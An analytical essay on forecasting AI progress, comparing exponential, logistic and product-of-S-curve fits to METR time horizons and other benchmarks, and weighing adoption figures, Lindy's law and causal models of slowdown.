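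The series is also easy to misread because OpenAI has reported different counts. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a billion monthly users in June 2026, a count that includes people who open ChatGPT once a month. On 30 July, *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026) relayed a report that the weekly count was still below a billion, seven months after OpenAI had planned to reach that number. On 31 July, a headline reproduced by *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) didn't specify the period.

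Even a consistent count of users is a poor guide to how much they use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. At 69% of the firms, staff were actively using AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Use can also grow without an increase in the number of users. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that the average active business user sent 1.4 times as many requests in late November 2026 as in late April, and 3.5 times as many to the company's most advanced reasoning models.

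Revenue depends on prices and how much each customer buys, as well as the number of customers, so it can't replace a count of users. Mediasat reports that OpenAI earns about $10 billion a quarter and has more than 100 million paying users, while Anthropic earned $17 billion in its latest quarter from about 40 million customers. If existing customers keep spending more, revenue can rise exponentially even after the number of customers stops growing.

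### Adoption and capability

Slower adoption is weak evidence that models are improving more slowly. Adoption can slow because the most eager users have already joined, because customers choose a rival, or because firms need time to reorganise their work. While ChatGPT's growth was slowing, the longest time horizon on METR's chart quadrupled within half a year.

Rising adoption also does not show that models are improving. If every developer had stopped work in November 2025, many firms could still have found new uses for the existing models. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studied companies' use of ChatGPT, calls adoption "only the beginning of deployment" because firms must still learn where AI fits into their work.

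Capability does affect adoption, since a model that can do more is useful to more firms. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve therefore sets the ceiling too low, and replaces it with three overlapping curves, one for each wave of technology. The reasoning is plausible, but in the paper's example the three ceilings add up to 10, the same as the ceiling of the single curve, so the waves change the path without changing the final level.

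Capability has had a modest measured effect on use so far. OpenAI compared 19 types of business department and found a correlation of 0.34 between how much GPT-5.6 improved on a department's typical tasks and how much faster that department's use of advanced models grew. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

Adoption can affect capability through investment. Sales help pay for chips and research, and expected sales persuade investors to pay for more. If adoption stalled and spending per customer didn't rise enough to compensate, developers would have less money for training compute, and capability growth could slow as it would in a chip shortage. The effect would probably take a year or more to appear, because developers commit to data centres long before they train models in them.

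## Fitting growth curves and comparing them

Time horizons and the ECI, unlike adoption, have no known limit, so evidence for a ceiling on them has to come from comparing curves that level off with curves that don't. A forecaster usually chooses which AI models to include and what scale to measure them on, lists candidate curves, fits each curve to the data, and then checks how well it predicts the results of models left out of the fitting. Reasonable people choose differently at every step, and some of those choices change the answer.

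### Choosing the models

Most charts of progress include a model only if it beat every earlier one when it came out, because the many small, cheap models would otherwise obscure the best that developers can do. But a month with four record-breaking releases then counts four times as much as a month with one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by repeating its analysis on four versions of the data: the record-breaking models, the main numbered releases of three large developers, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

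*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fitted the trend behind its thousandfold projection to a much narrower selection, the 10 of METR's 32 models that had "gpt" in their names. That excluded every Claude model and OpenAI's own o1 and o3, so the fitted data have a gap of more than a year after GPT-4o.

The starting date can matter even more. METR's full series, which starts in 2019, has a doubling time of 196 days. In January 2026 METR also reported doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which correspond to growth by factors of 7 and 17 a year. If growth were exponential at a constant rate, the three doubling times would be equal apart from noise. Either growth sped up or the shorter series depend on a few unusual models. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and they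 put little confidence in the trend for those years.

Unreleased models can also affect the result. Anthropic gave METR access to internal results for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier put its speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers both figures. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the extra models change the shape of the curve. He thinks one could defend a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate using public models alone, but not once the internal models are included.

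Some forecasters leave out the strongest models because METR's tasks are too easy to measure them well. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows a METR rule and drops every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule is sensible, but it removes the newest models, which would be the first to show a slowdown. It can also bias the slope downwards, because if two equally good models measure 15 and 17 hours by chance, it keeps only the one at 15.

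### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Forecasters usually fit curves by least squares. They square the gap between the curve and each model's measured horizon, then choose the curve with the smallest sum of squares. They can measure the gap in minutes or in logarithms. The table shows an invented series that quadruples twice and then only doubles, with the best-fitting exponential for each way of measuring the gap.

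| Year | Measured horizon (minutes) | Exponential fitted in logarithms | Exponential fitted in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 23 |
| 2 | 64 | 49 | 55 |
| 3 | 128 | 158 | 130 |

In the logarithmic fit, the horizon doubles every 7.1 months and reaches a predicted 28 hours in year 5. When fitted in minutes, it doubles every 9.6 months and reaches a predicted 12 hours in the same year.

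The fits differ because the sum of squared errors in minutes depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. An error of 25% is one minute on a four-minute horizon and three hours on a 12-hour horizon. Once squared, the three-hour error counts 32,400 times as much. The fit in minutes therefore gets the last model nearly right but puts the first at more than twice its measured horizon. The fit in logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight.

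Whether to fit the trend to logarithms depends on how the measurement errors behave. METR's estimate for the original GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Both intervals extend by a factor of about two in either direction. This proportional error favours logarithms, which both METR and Epoch AI use for the trend.

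A forecaster has to use the same measure for every curve in a comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their S-curve and METR's exponential minimise different errors and aren't directly comparable.

Even on a logarithmic scale, the shape of a growth curve can depend on how capability is measured. Nguyen and Fithian found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI models. In that range, a curve fitted to their corrected horizons may show a burst of growth that a curve fitted to ability would not. Their reanalysis did remove one worry about circularity. The exponential trend isn't built into the measurements, because METR's method never uses release dates to estimate horizons.

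### How late a logistic curve leaves its exponential

Far below its ceiling, the logistic curve L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t₀))) is almost equal to the exponential

E(t) = K · e^(r(t−t₀))

which grows at the same initial rate r. Dividing one by the other gives

L/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t−t₀)))

and the shortfall, the fraction by which the logistic lies below its matching exponential, is

1 − L/E = e^(r(t−t₀)) / (1 + e^(r(t−t₀))) = L/K

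So the shortfall equals the share of the ceiling already reached. A curve at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential. The next table converts this into time, assuming a doubling time of four months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023.

| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall | Doublings before the inflection point | Time from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 27 months before |
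| 5% | 4.2 | 17 months before |
| 10% | 3.2 | 13 months before |
| 25% | 1.6 | 6 months before |
| 50% | 0 | at the inflection point |
| 75% | – | 6 months after |

METR's error intervals are much wider than the early gaps between the exponential and logistic curves. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, so a measurement with an interval that wide can rule out an exponential prediction only if the prediction is more than 2.3 times too high. The measurement would then be at least 56% below the prediction, a gap that a logistic curve reaches about six weeks after its inflection point. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimate of 12 hours and an upper end of 66 hours, reaching a large enough gap would take almost nine months. Lee explains that this model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to locate its limit.

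A series of models is more informative than these single intervals suggest. Kwa and colleagues note that the errors are highly correlated between models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy lengthens every model's estimated horizon. That error moves the whole line up but hardly changes its slope or shape.

Another difficulty is that an exponential fitted to data from a logistic curve absorbs part of the bend, because nobody knows in advance which exponential the curve initially followed. Suppose METR could measure the time horizons of seven models without error, and they lay exactly on a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of four months. The models come out four months apart, the last of them four months before the inflection point. The last model's horizon is already 33% below the exponential that the curve initially followed. Yet the best-fitting exponential, which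 doubles every 4.4 months, passes within about 10% of all seven horizons and explains 99.8% of the variation in their logarithms (R² = 0.998). Two years after the last model, the fitted exponential's prediction is about 17 times too high.

### Listing the candidate curves

A comparison can only find the best of the curves it includes, and "S-curve" can mean two quite different curves. Suppose horizons start near one minute and can never exceed 4,096 minutes, or about 68 hours. If the horizon itself is logistic, the doubling time stays almost constant for most of the climb. At 64 minutes the proportional growth rate is still 98% of its initial value, and the inflection point comes at 2,048 minutes, one doubling below the ceiling.

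If the ceiling is instead on the logarithm of the horizon, the number of doublings follows the S-curve. Growing from 1 minute to 4,096 minutes takes 12 doublings. The inflection point comes after six, at 64 minutes, which is under 2% of the final horizon, and each later doubling takes longer than the one before. A forecaster who assumes this ceiling will therefore expect a long, gradual slowdown instead of the rather abrupt one that a ceiling on the horizon itself produces.

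A curve with a ceiling on the logarithm of the time horizon also bends upwards on a logarithmic axis before it bends downwards. An upward bend on METR's chart is therefore evidence against a constant doubling time, but not against a ceiling.

In an appendix to the original study, Kwa and colleagues compare their exponential with other curves. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96. A straight line fitted poorly, as did a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They decided against curves with more parameters because they expected them to overfit, which means following the noise in the data as well as the trend. One such curve was a double exponential, whose growth rate itself rises exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it would have fitted the data at least as well.

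They also considered a logistic curve, which would put a ceiling on the horizon, and judged it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The seven-model example supports that judgment. It also shows that an exponential can have an R² of 0.998 on perfectly logistic data, so the high R² is not evidence against a logistic curve. The exponential was a reasonable default with only 12 frontier models, but the appendix gives no reason to expect exponential growth to continue.

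Choosing one curve also makes a forecast look too certain. Kwa and colleagues randomly altered their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and recalculated when models would reach a horizon of one working month. The dates clustered around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which this exercise included.

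### Predicting models that the fit has not seen

A more flexible curve always fits the same data at least as well as a simpler one, so forecasters also need to cross-validate it by testing it on data kept back from the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian did by keeping back some tasks. A test of forecasting should keep back data from after the period used for fitting.

An exponential fitted to Lee's figures for GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and o1 (40 minutes, December 2024) doubles every 6.3 months. It predicts 96 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, but the measured figure was 3 hours. Adding GPT-5 to the fit shortens the doubling time to 5.5 months and predicts 5.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the measured figure was 12 hours. Both predictions were too low, as they would be if growth were speeding up. Predictions that were repeatedly too high would suggest a slowdown. The evidence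 for a speedup is thin, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, just below the prediction.

*The Customer Is the Builder* splits its models once, at what it calls the coding-agent break, fitting the trend to the earlier models and checking it against the later ones. It also resamples its models 10,000 times to get a range of dates for future horizons. It warns that this range doesn't reflect uncertainty about METR's tasks, and that a successful check can't validate the future path.

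The largest test of this kind is Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which compared eight curves on each of four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. Three of the curves were a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line with at most one break. The other five were smooth, accelerating curves, ranging from a very gentle one to a hyperbola. These five included an exponential curve, which means double-exponential growth in the horizon when fitted to its logarithm.

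Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the procedure. The first METR fit used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI measured the predictions' root mean square error at several distances, from the next model to a year ahead. It had chosen six months as the main distance beforehand, so it could not pick one afterwards that suited the results. It also checked whether the best-scoring curve changed when it dropped single observations or blocks of 10% of the daily data.

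On the ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Forecasts therefore depend on which fit is used, since two lines imply one change to a new, steady pace, while an accelerating curve implies that the pace keeps rising.

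On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed an acceleration. The other measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and Epoch AI warns that its finding may not hold for work that is harder to check.

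Epoch AI already knew about reasoning models when it chose which curves to test. A forecaster in early 2024 would probably not have thought to give those models a separate line, so the winning curve benefited somewhat from hindsight, even though it was fitted only to earlier data. The list also included no curve that approaches a ceiling, so the study didn't test whether an S-curve would have predicted as well. It is still good evidence that progress on these tasks sped up around 2024.

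### Equal fits and different dates

Moss did include a curve with a ceiling. METR estimates horizons first and then fits a trend to them, whereas Moss's Bayesian reanalysis estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the trend in ability together. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called the prior, and narrows it as far as the data allow. In Moss's model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and a ceiling on ability means a ceiling on the logarithm of the horizon.

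He compared a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating S-curve. They fitted METR's newer data about equally well: on a score that measures how well each model predicts observations left out of the fit, they differed by at most about 6 points, which is small for a data set with thousands of results. Their predictions for two future 50% horizons were far apart. (The 125-year horizon is one that Moss links to AI Futures' forecasts of an automated coder.)

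| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon, mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
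| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The line and the quadratic are 10 months apart at one month and 31 months apart at 125 years. The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss says, because he treated the human times as exactly known.

The power law allowed for growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the fit favoured faster. This is compatible with the good fit of the saturating curve, because an S-curve in ability also accelerates in its first half. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. His estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data held almost no information about it.

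His test is easier to pass than Epoch AI's because it leaves out one observation at a time, and each usually has neighbours on both sides. If each observation is one model's result on one task, the same model's other results already reveal its ability. A trend can therefore do well on this test and still forecast badly. The near-tie shows that METR's existing results reveal little about the shape of the trend, and a test on later models might separate the four curves better.

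One of the METR staff who replied below the post pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected most of the alternatives to fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their scores were even closer than before, within about 3 points, so the longer series did not show which curve fits best. The combined data has a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a single smooth curve fits poorly. Moss had considered a line with a break but didn't fit one to the combined data because the programs take so long to run. The comparison therefore lacks the sort of trend that predicted best in Epoch AI's study, a break or a pair of lines.

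The replies also addressed Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method but did not concede that its figures were right. METR's figure was 42 minutes for what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's statistical model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss treated rough estimates of human time as measured times. Moss estimates that this dispute shifts forecasts by at most about a year, though his own dates for a one-month horizon at 80% success move by 11 to 20 months.

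### Faults and their signs

Forecasters also need to check which edition of the data they are using. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Both doubling times are based on mostly the same models, and METR attributes the change to lower estimates for the older models and higher estimates for the recent ones. METR's February 2026 progress report also mentions a corrected modelling error. Combining old and new figures in one series can produce a bend in the curve that does not reflect a change in AI progress.

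The table lists this fault with others that readers can look for in any published curve.

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A few models determine the trend | The doubling time changes a lot when one model drops out or the start date moves | Refit without each model in turn and from several start dates |
| Curves minimise different errors | One curve matches the newest models and misses the oldest by a factor of two or more | Refit every curve in logarithms |
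| Extra parameters win automatically | The only evidence is a close fit to the data used for fitting | Predict later models |
| A rival curve is missing | No candidate can level off, or none can speed up | Add one of each |
| Hindsight shaped the list of curves | A break coincides with an event that nobody had predicted | Test the curve on models released after its publication |
| The benchmark is nearly saturated | The newest model passes most of the longest tasks, and its interval reaches several times the estimate | Wait for harder tasks, or treat the result as a lower bound |
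| The series mixes editions | The same model has different scores in different sources | Use one edition throughout |
| The interval assumes one curve | Other curves that fit as well give dates outside it | Report the dates from all of them |
| Growth has already changed | Several new models in a row miss the prediction on the same side | Refit with a break and test it on the next models |

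## Forecasting when growth will slow

Most people who expect AI progress to slow don't say when, but Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a date. They estimated that the time horizons on METR's chart had passed their inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared in February 2026. The preprint's title is a question, while the version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The goal stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

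The paper fits a single S-curve to the horizons and then a model that multiplies two S-curves. The two models forecast different things, so they need separate tests.

### A single S-curve

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the newest models almost all the weight.

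A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of that point also determines the ceiling. In the version of METR's data that the paper used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The fitted curve misses individual models by several minutes, so its exact ceiling could be about 20 minutes higher or lower.

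The paper compares its curves by mean squared error. The square root, in the last column, gives the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two components, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Product, both components flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
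| Product, both components exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The table is weak evidence about the shape of growth, even though the single logistic has easily the lowest error. The exponential product becomes a plain exponential if its second component contributes nothing, so it could have matched METR's own curve, which has an error of 340. It scored 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted the products to the models' passes and failures on individual tasks, then measured their error in minutes. The logistic product likewise includes the single logistic as a special case, yet has more than seven times its error. Despite their own caveat about such comparisons, Ge and colleagues take the logistic product's lead over the exponential one as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible, which the table can't establish.

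The ceiling is also very sensitive to the choice of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out about four and a half months apart, with horizons of 56, 109 and 173 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.95 over the first interval and 1.59 over the second, and the logistic curve through the three points has a ceiling of 4.6 hours and an inflection point in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but had a horizon of 289 minutes. If it is used as the third point instead, the second growth factor is 2.65 and no logistic curve passes through all three points.

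METR chose not to fit a logistic curve partly because of this sensitivity. With data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings. METR also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic with a distant ceiling would fit about as well as an exponential.

METR had published the Claude Opus 4.5 result on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported it as the longest horizon yet. The result was 40% above the implied ceiling, but its 95% interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so on its own it didn't refute the curve. The Decoder also reported that the model's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, which favoured the sceptics.

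The next results were much harder to reconcile with a ceiling of 3.4 hours. METR added GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, at about six hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, at about 12. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that figure along with METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

These figures come from METR's newer task suite, which gives somewhat longer horizons for recent models and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, slightly above the lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval. Different modelling choices wouldn't make the curve fit the results either. METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its method lower recent models' 50% horizons but generally leave them within their intervals. One noisy result at 12 hours might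 be a fluke, but Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was three times the adjusted ceiling.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the horizons are much shorter at 80%. He is right that a 50% horizon is no guide to reliability, but the Wharton curve was a forecast of the 50% horizon, so it has to be tested against that. The 80% horizon has also grown. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about that curve's maximum for the 50% horizon.

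### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for the slowdown. Ge and colleagues suggest that base capability, which comes from larger models and more data, grew exponentially until scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason then produced a new burst of growth, and the two bursts together looked like one long exponential. In slightly simplified notation, the horizon h at date d is

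h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is base capability, r is reasoning capability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Both b and r follow logistic curves from 0 to 1, and r counts only for models with reasoning switched on. The components multiply because reasoning needs a good base model to work with and makes that model more useful.

The fit puts the inflection point of base capability at 21 November 2024, two months after the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out. It puts the inflection point of reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint appeared.

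The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler product, in which k logistic curves have inflection points spaced evenly in time. Well before its inflection point, each curve grows at a proportional rate of about 1. Well after it, the rate is close to 0. When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add, so the product grows at a rate roughly equal to the number of curves that still have their inflection points ahead of them. With three curves whose inflection points come in years 4, 8 and 12, the result is:

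| Year | Inflection points still ahead | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.98 | 2.8 months |
| 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.2 months |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 8.3 months |
| 14 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.7 years |

The theorem confirms this general pattern of exponential growth, then slowing growth, then a plateau. But its bounds are loose, and between years 4 and 8 in the example, the upper bound is about 60,000 times the lower one.

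In the theorem's product, growth can only slow down, because all the components grow from the beginning and stop contributing to growth one by one. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the speedup in METR's data, where the doubling time is much shorter for recent models than for the full series. The fitted model can accommodate the speedup only because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and a great deal later.

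The model also gives no independent reason to expect a plateau. It multiplies a fixed number of components, k, each with a ceiling, so the product must level off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes a plateau without further breakthroughs, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming. They also concede that nobody has validated the multiplication and that two components leave out a lot, such as better training methods and purpose-built data sets.

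### Testing the product model

Claude Opus 4.6's result doesn't favor either the product model or METR's exponential, because the two give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026 and both were too low in February. A trend that starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches just under four hours by February, a third of the figure measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

Results from later AI models can test the product model, because it also has a ceiling. The same trend reaches about six hours on 6 June 2026, when the two forecasts were still close together. On that date the reasoning component was, by definition, at half its maximum, and the base component should have been near its maximum. The product could therefore at most roughly double, to about 12 hours, or 18 hours after allowing for the newer task suite.

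In November 2026, after METR had updated its chart, Faisal (2026) relayed a report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about one working week. At 40 hours, that is more than twice the adjusted ceiling. The figure is second-hand, and METR had changed its tasks again, but the gap is large. The two-component model therefore seems to have failed too, though it took longer to fail than the single curve.

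Later evidence also counts against its account of base capability. If that component had passed its inflection point in November 2024, it should have been levelling off by 2026. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast early that year. Loss is a poor measure of capability, but it would not fall faster if the technology were exhausted.

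Results from ordinary research work are less dramatic than METR's. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Those endpoints rule out a plateau over the whole period, but we can't tell from them whether growth slowed after July. Naam argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. That is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations as forecasts of real work, but it isn't evidence of levelling off, since growth can be slower than forecast and still steady.

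Adding a third component could fix the product model. Marcus suggests a candidate when he attributes much of the recent improvement to code interpreters, checking tools and other software around the language model. The new version might fit well, and it would predict a later plateau. But if modelers can add a component whenever the forecast is wrong, the model can forecast a slowdown only when someone can say in advance how many components there will be.

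### Do technologies follow one S-curve?

Ge and colleagues assume that each component follows an S-curve, even though the total may not. In 2005 the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis tested that assumption on 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance typically rose in steps, with long flat periods between jumps, more than along a single S-curve. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times, and others never did.

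Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stopped improving for almost two decades and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. A large improvement then put gas discharge ahead again. A forecaster who had fitted an S-curve to gas discharge during those two decades would have estimated a ceiling that looked convincing but was too low.

This makes a plateau weaker evidence of a permanent limit, for base models as much as for lamps. It gives little support to exponential forecasts, though, because a technology that improves in jumps can also stop improving for 20 years without warning. If AI progress has been smoother than that, it may be because many separate improvements overlap, in areas such as chips, data and training methods. Progress would then stay smooth only if new improvements kept coming, which the smoothness of the past curve doesn't guarantee.

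Fourteen commercial products are a small sample for judging AI. The study is most useful as a caution against assuming that every technology follows an S-curve.

### Slowdowns that forecasters called too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives the Wharton paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". He is right about the single curve, which the next model added far exceeded. He is less fair in calling it a prediction of the likely future, because Ge and colleagues said continued exponential growth was plausible and they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. He also doesn't discuss the product model separately.

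Forecasts of solar power rank second. Alexander reproduces a chart by A.E. Hoekstra in which a series of official projections each showed yearly installations levelling off at about their current rate, while actual installations kept growing. He attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The agency presents its projections as scenarios that depend on stated policy assumptions, so they are not quite failed forecasts. But they were a poor guide for anyone who used them as forecasts, because they were too low year after year.

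The third example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In the countries Alexander shows, the rate kept falling steadily, while each new projection showed the decline slowing almost immediately. He accepts that the decline must end eventually and thinks it may have just ended in South Korea, though not yet in Colombia or Chile.

In both cases forecasters were right that growth or decline couldn't continue forever, but wrong to assume that the change would begin immediately. A forecaster can check for this error by comparing successive forecasts. If the predicted turning point always falls just after the latest data, its date probably comes from the forecaster's expectations.

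Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. Estimating that would require a list of forecasts made before the outcome was known, including ones that correctly predicted when growth would slow and ones that extrapolated an exponential too far.

He does include one real ceiling, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, set by an SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft in 1976. He says the last technology reached its limit and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a better one. The ceiling also depends on what counts as an aircraft. The rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried aloft and released, had flown about twice as fast in 1967. Measures of AI capability can also reach limits that apply only to one method or one definition.

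### Lindy's law

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The argument is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life. If the trend is t years old, the chance that it ends within another s years is

P = s / (t + s)

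Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should estimate an 86% chance (60/70) that it will erupt within the next hour. If the sign said 100,000 years, the chance would be negligible.

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half at seven more years, which is therefore the median forecast. (He also calls this the average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because extremely long-lived trends are not rare enough.)

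The estimated chance that a trend will end within two years depends heavily on its starting date. Counting from o1-preview in September 2024, the trend was about two and a quarter years old in December 2026. Dividing two years by the trend's age plus two gives 2/4.25, or a 47% chance. If the trend is instead the growth of computing power since the 1960s, the chance is about 3%. Both trends are real, and this calculation doesn't show which one to use.

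Alexander's wording supports the later date, because he says the forecast should depend on how long ago the trend last changed, and METR's doubling time shortened around 2024. But this rule covers speedups as well as slowdowns, so the 47% is the chance of either. The chance of a slowdown alone must be lower, though we can't use Lindy's law to work out how much lower.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start arguing about a trend when it has become striking or when its latest points have begun to look odd. Either moment can be unrepresentative of the trend's whole course.

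Lindy's law also fails to account for ageing. It gives a 90-year-old even odds of living to 180. Similarly, a growth trend that is using up a fixed resource becomes more likely to end each year, but the law treats it as less likely to end. The law is useful for answering someone who is sure that AI progress will stop next year but can't say why. Forecasters shouldn't rely on it much once they have evidence about causes.

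### When a causal model should take over

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast when growth will slow is to understand the process driving the growth. Epidemiologists, for example, can estimate how fast a disease spreads, how soon people recover and how many can still catch it. They can use those estimates to forecast the turning point while the case count still looks exponential.

A causal model is worth preferring when it is based on something that is running out, and someone can measure how much is left and how fast it is going. For example, developers can increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than total training compute while it is a small share of the total, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while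 the total grows fourfold. Its share then rises by a factor of 2.5 a year and passes half after about four years and three months. If the starting share was actually 5%, it passes half after about two and a half years.

So a fivefold error in the starting share moves the date by less than two years. Large errors have little effect on forecasts of this kind because exponential growth quickly makes up the difference. The ceiling of a fitted curve is not robust in this way, and in the three-model example it disappeared when one model replaced another.

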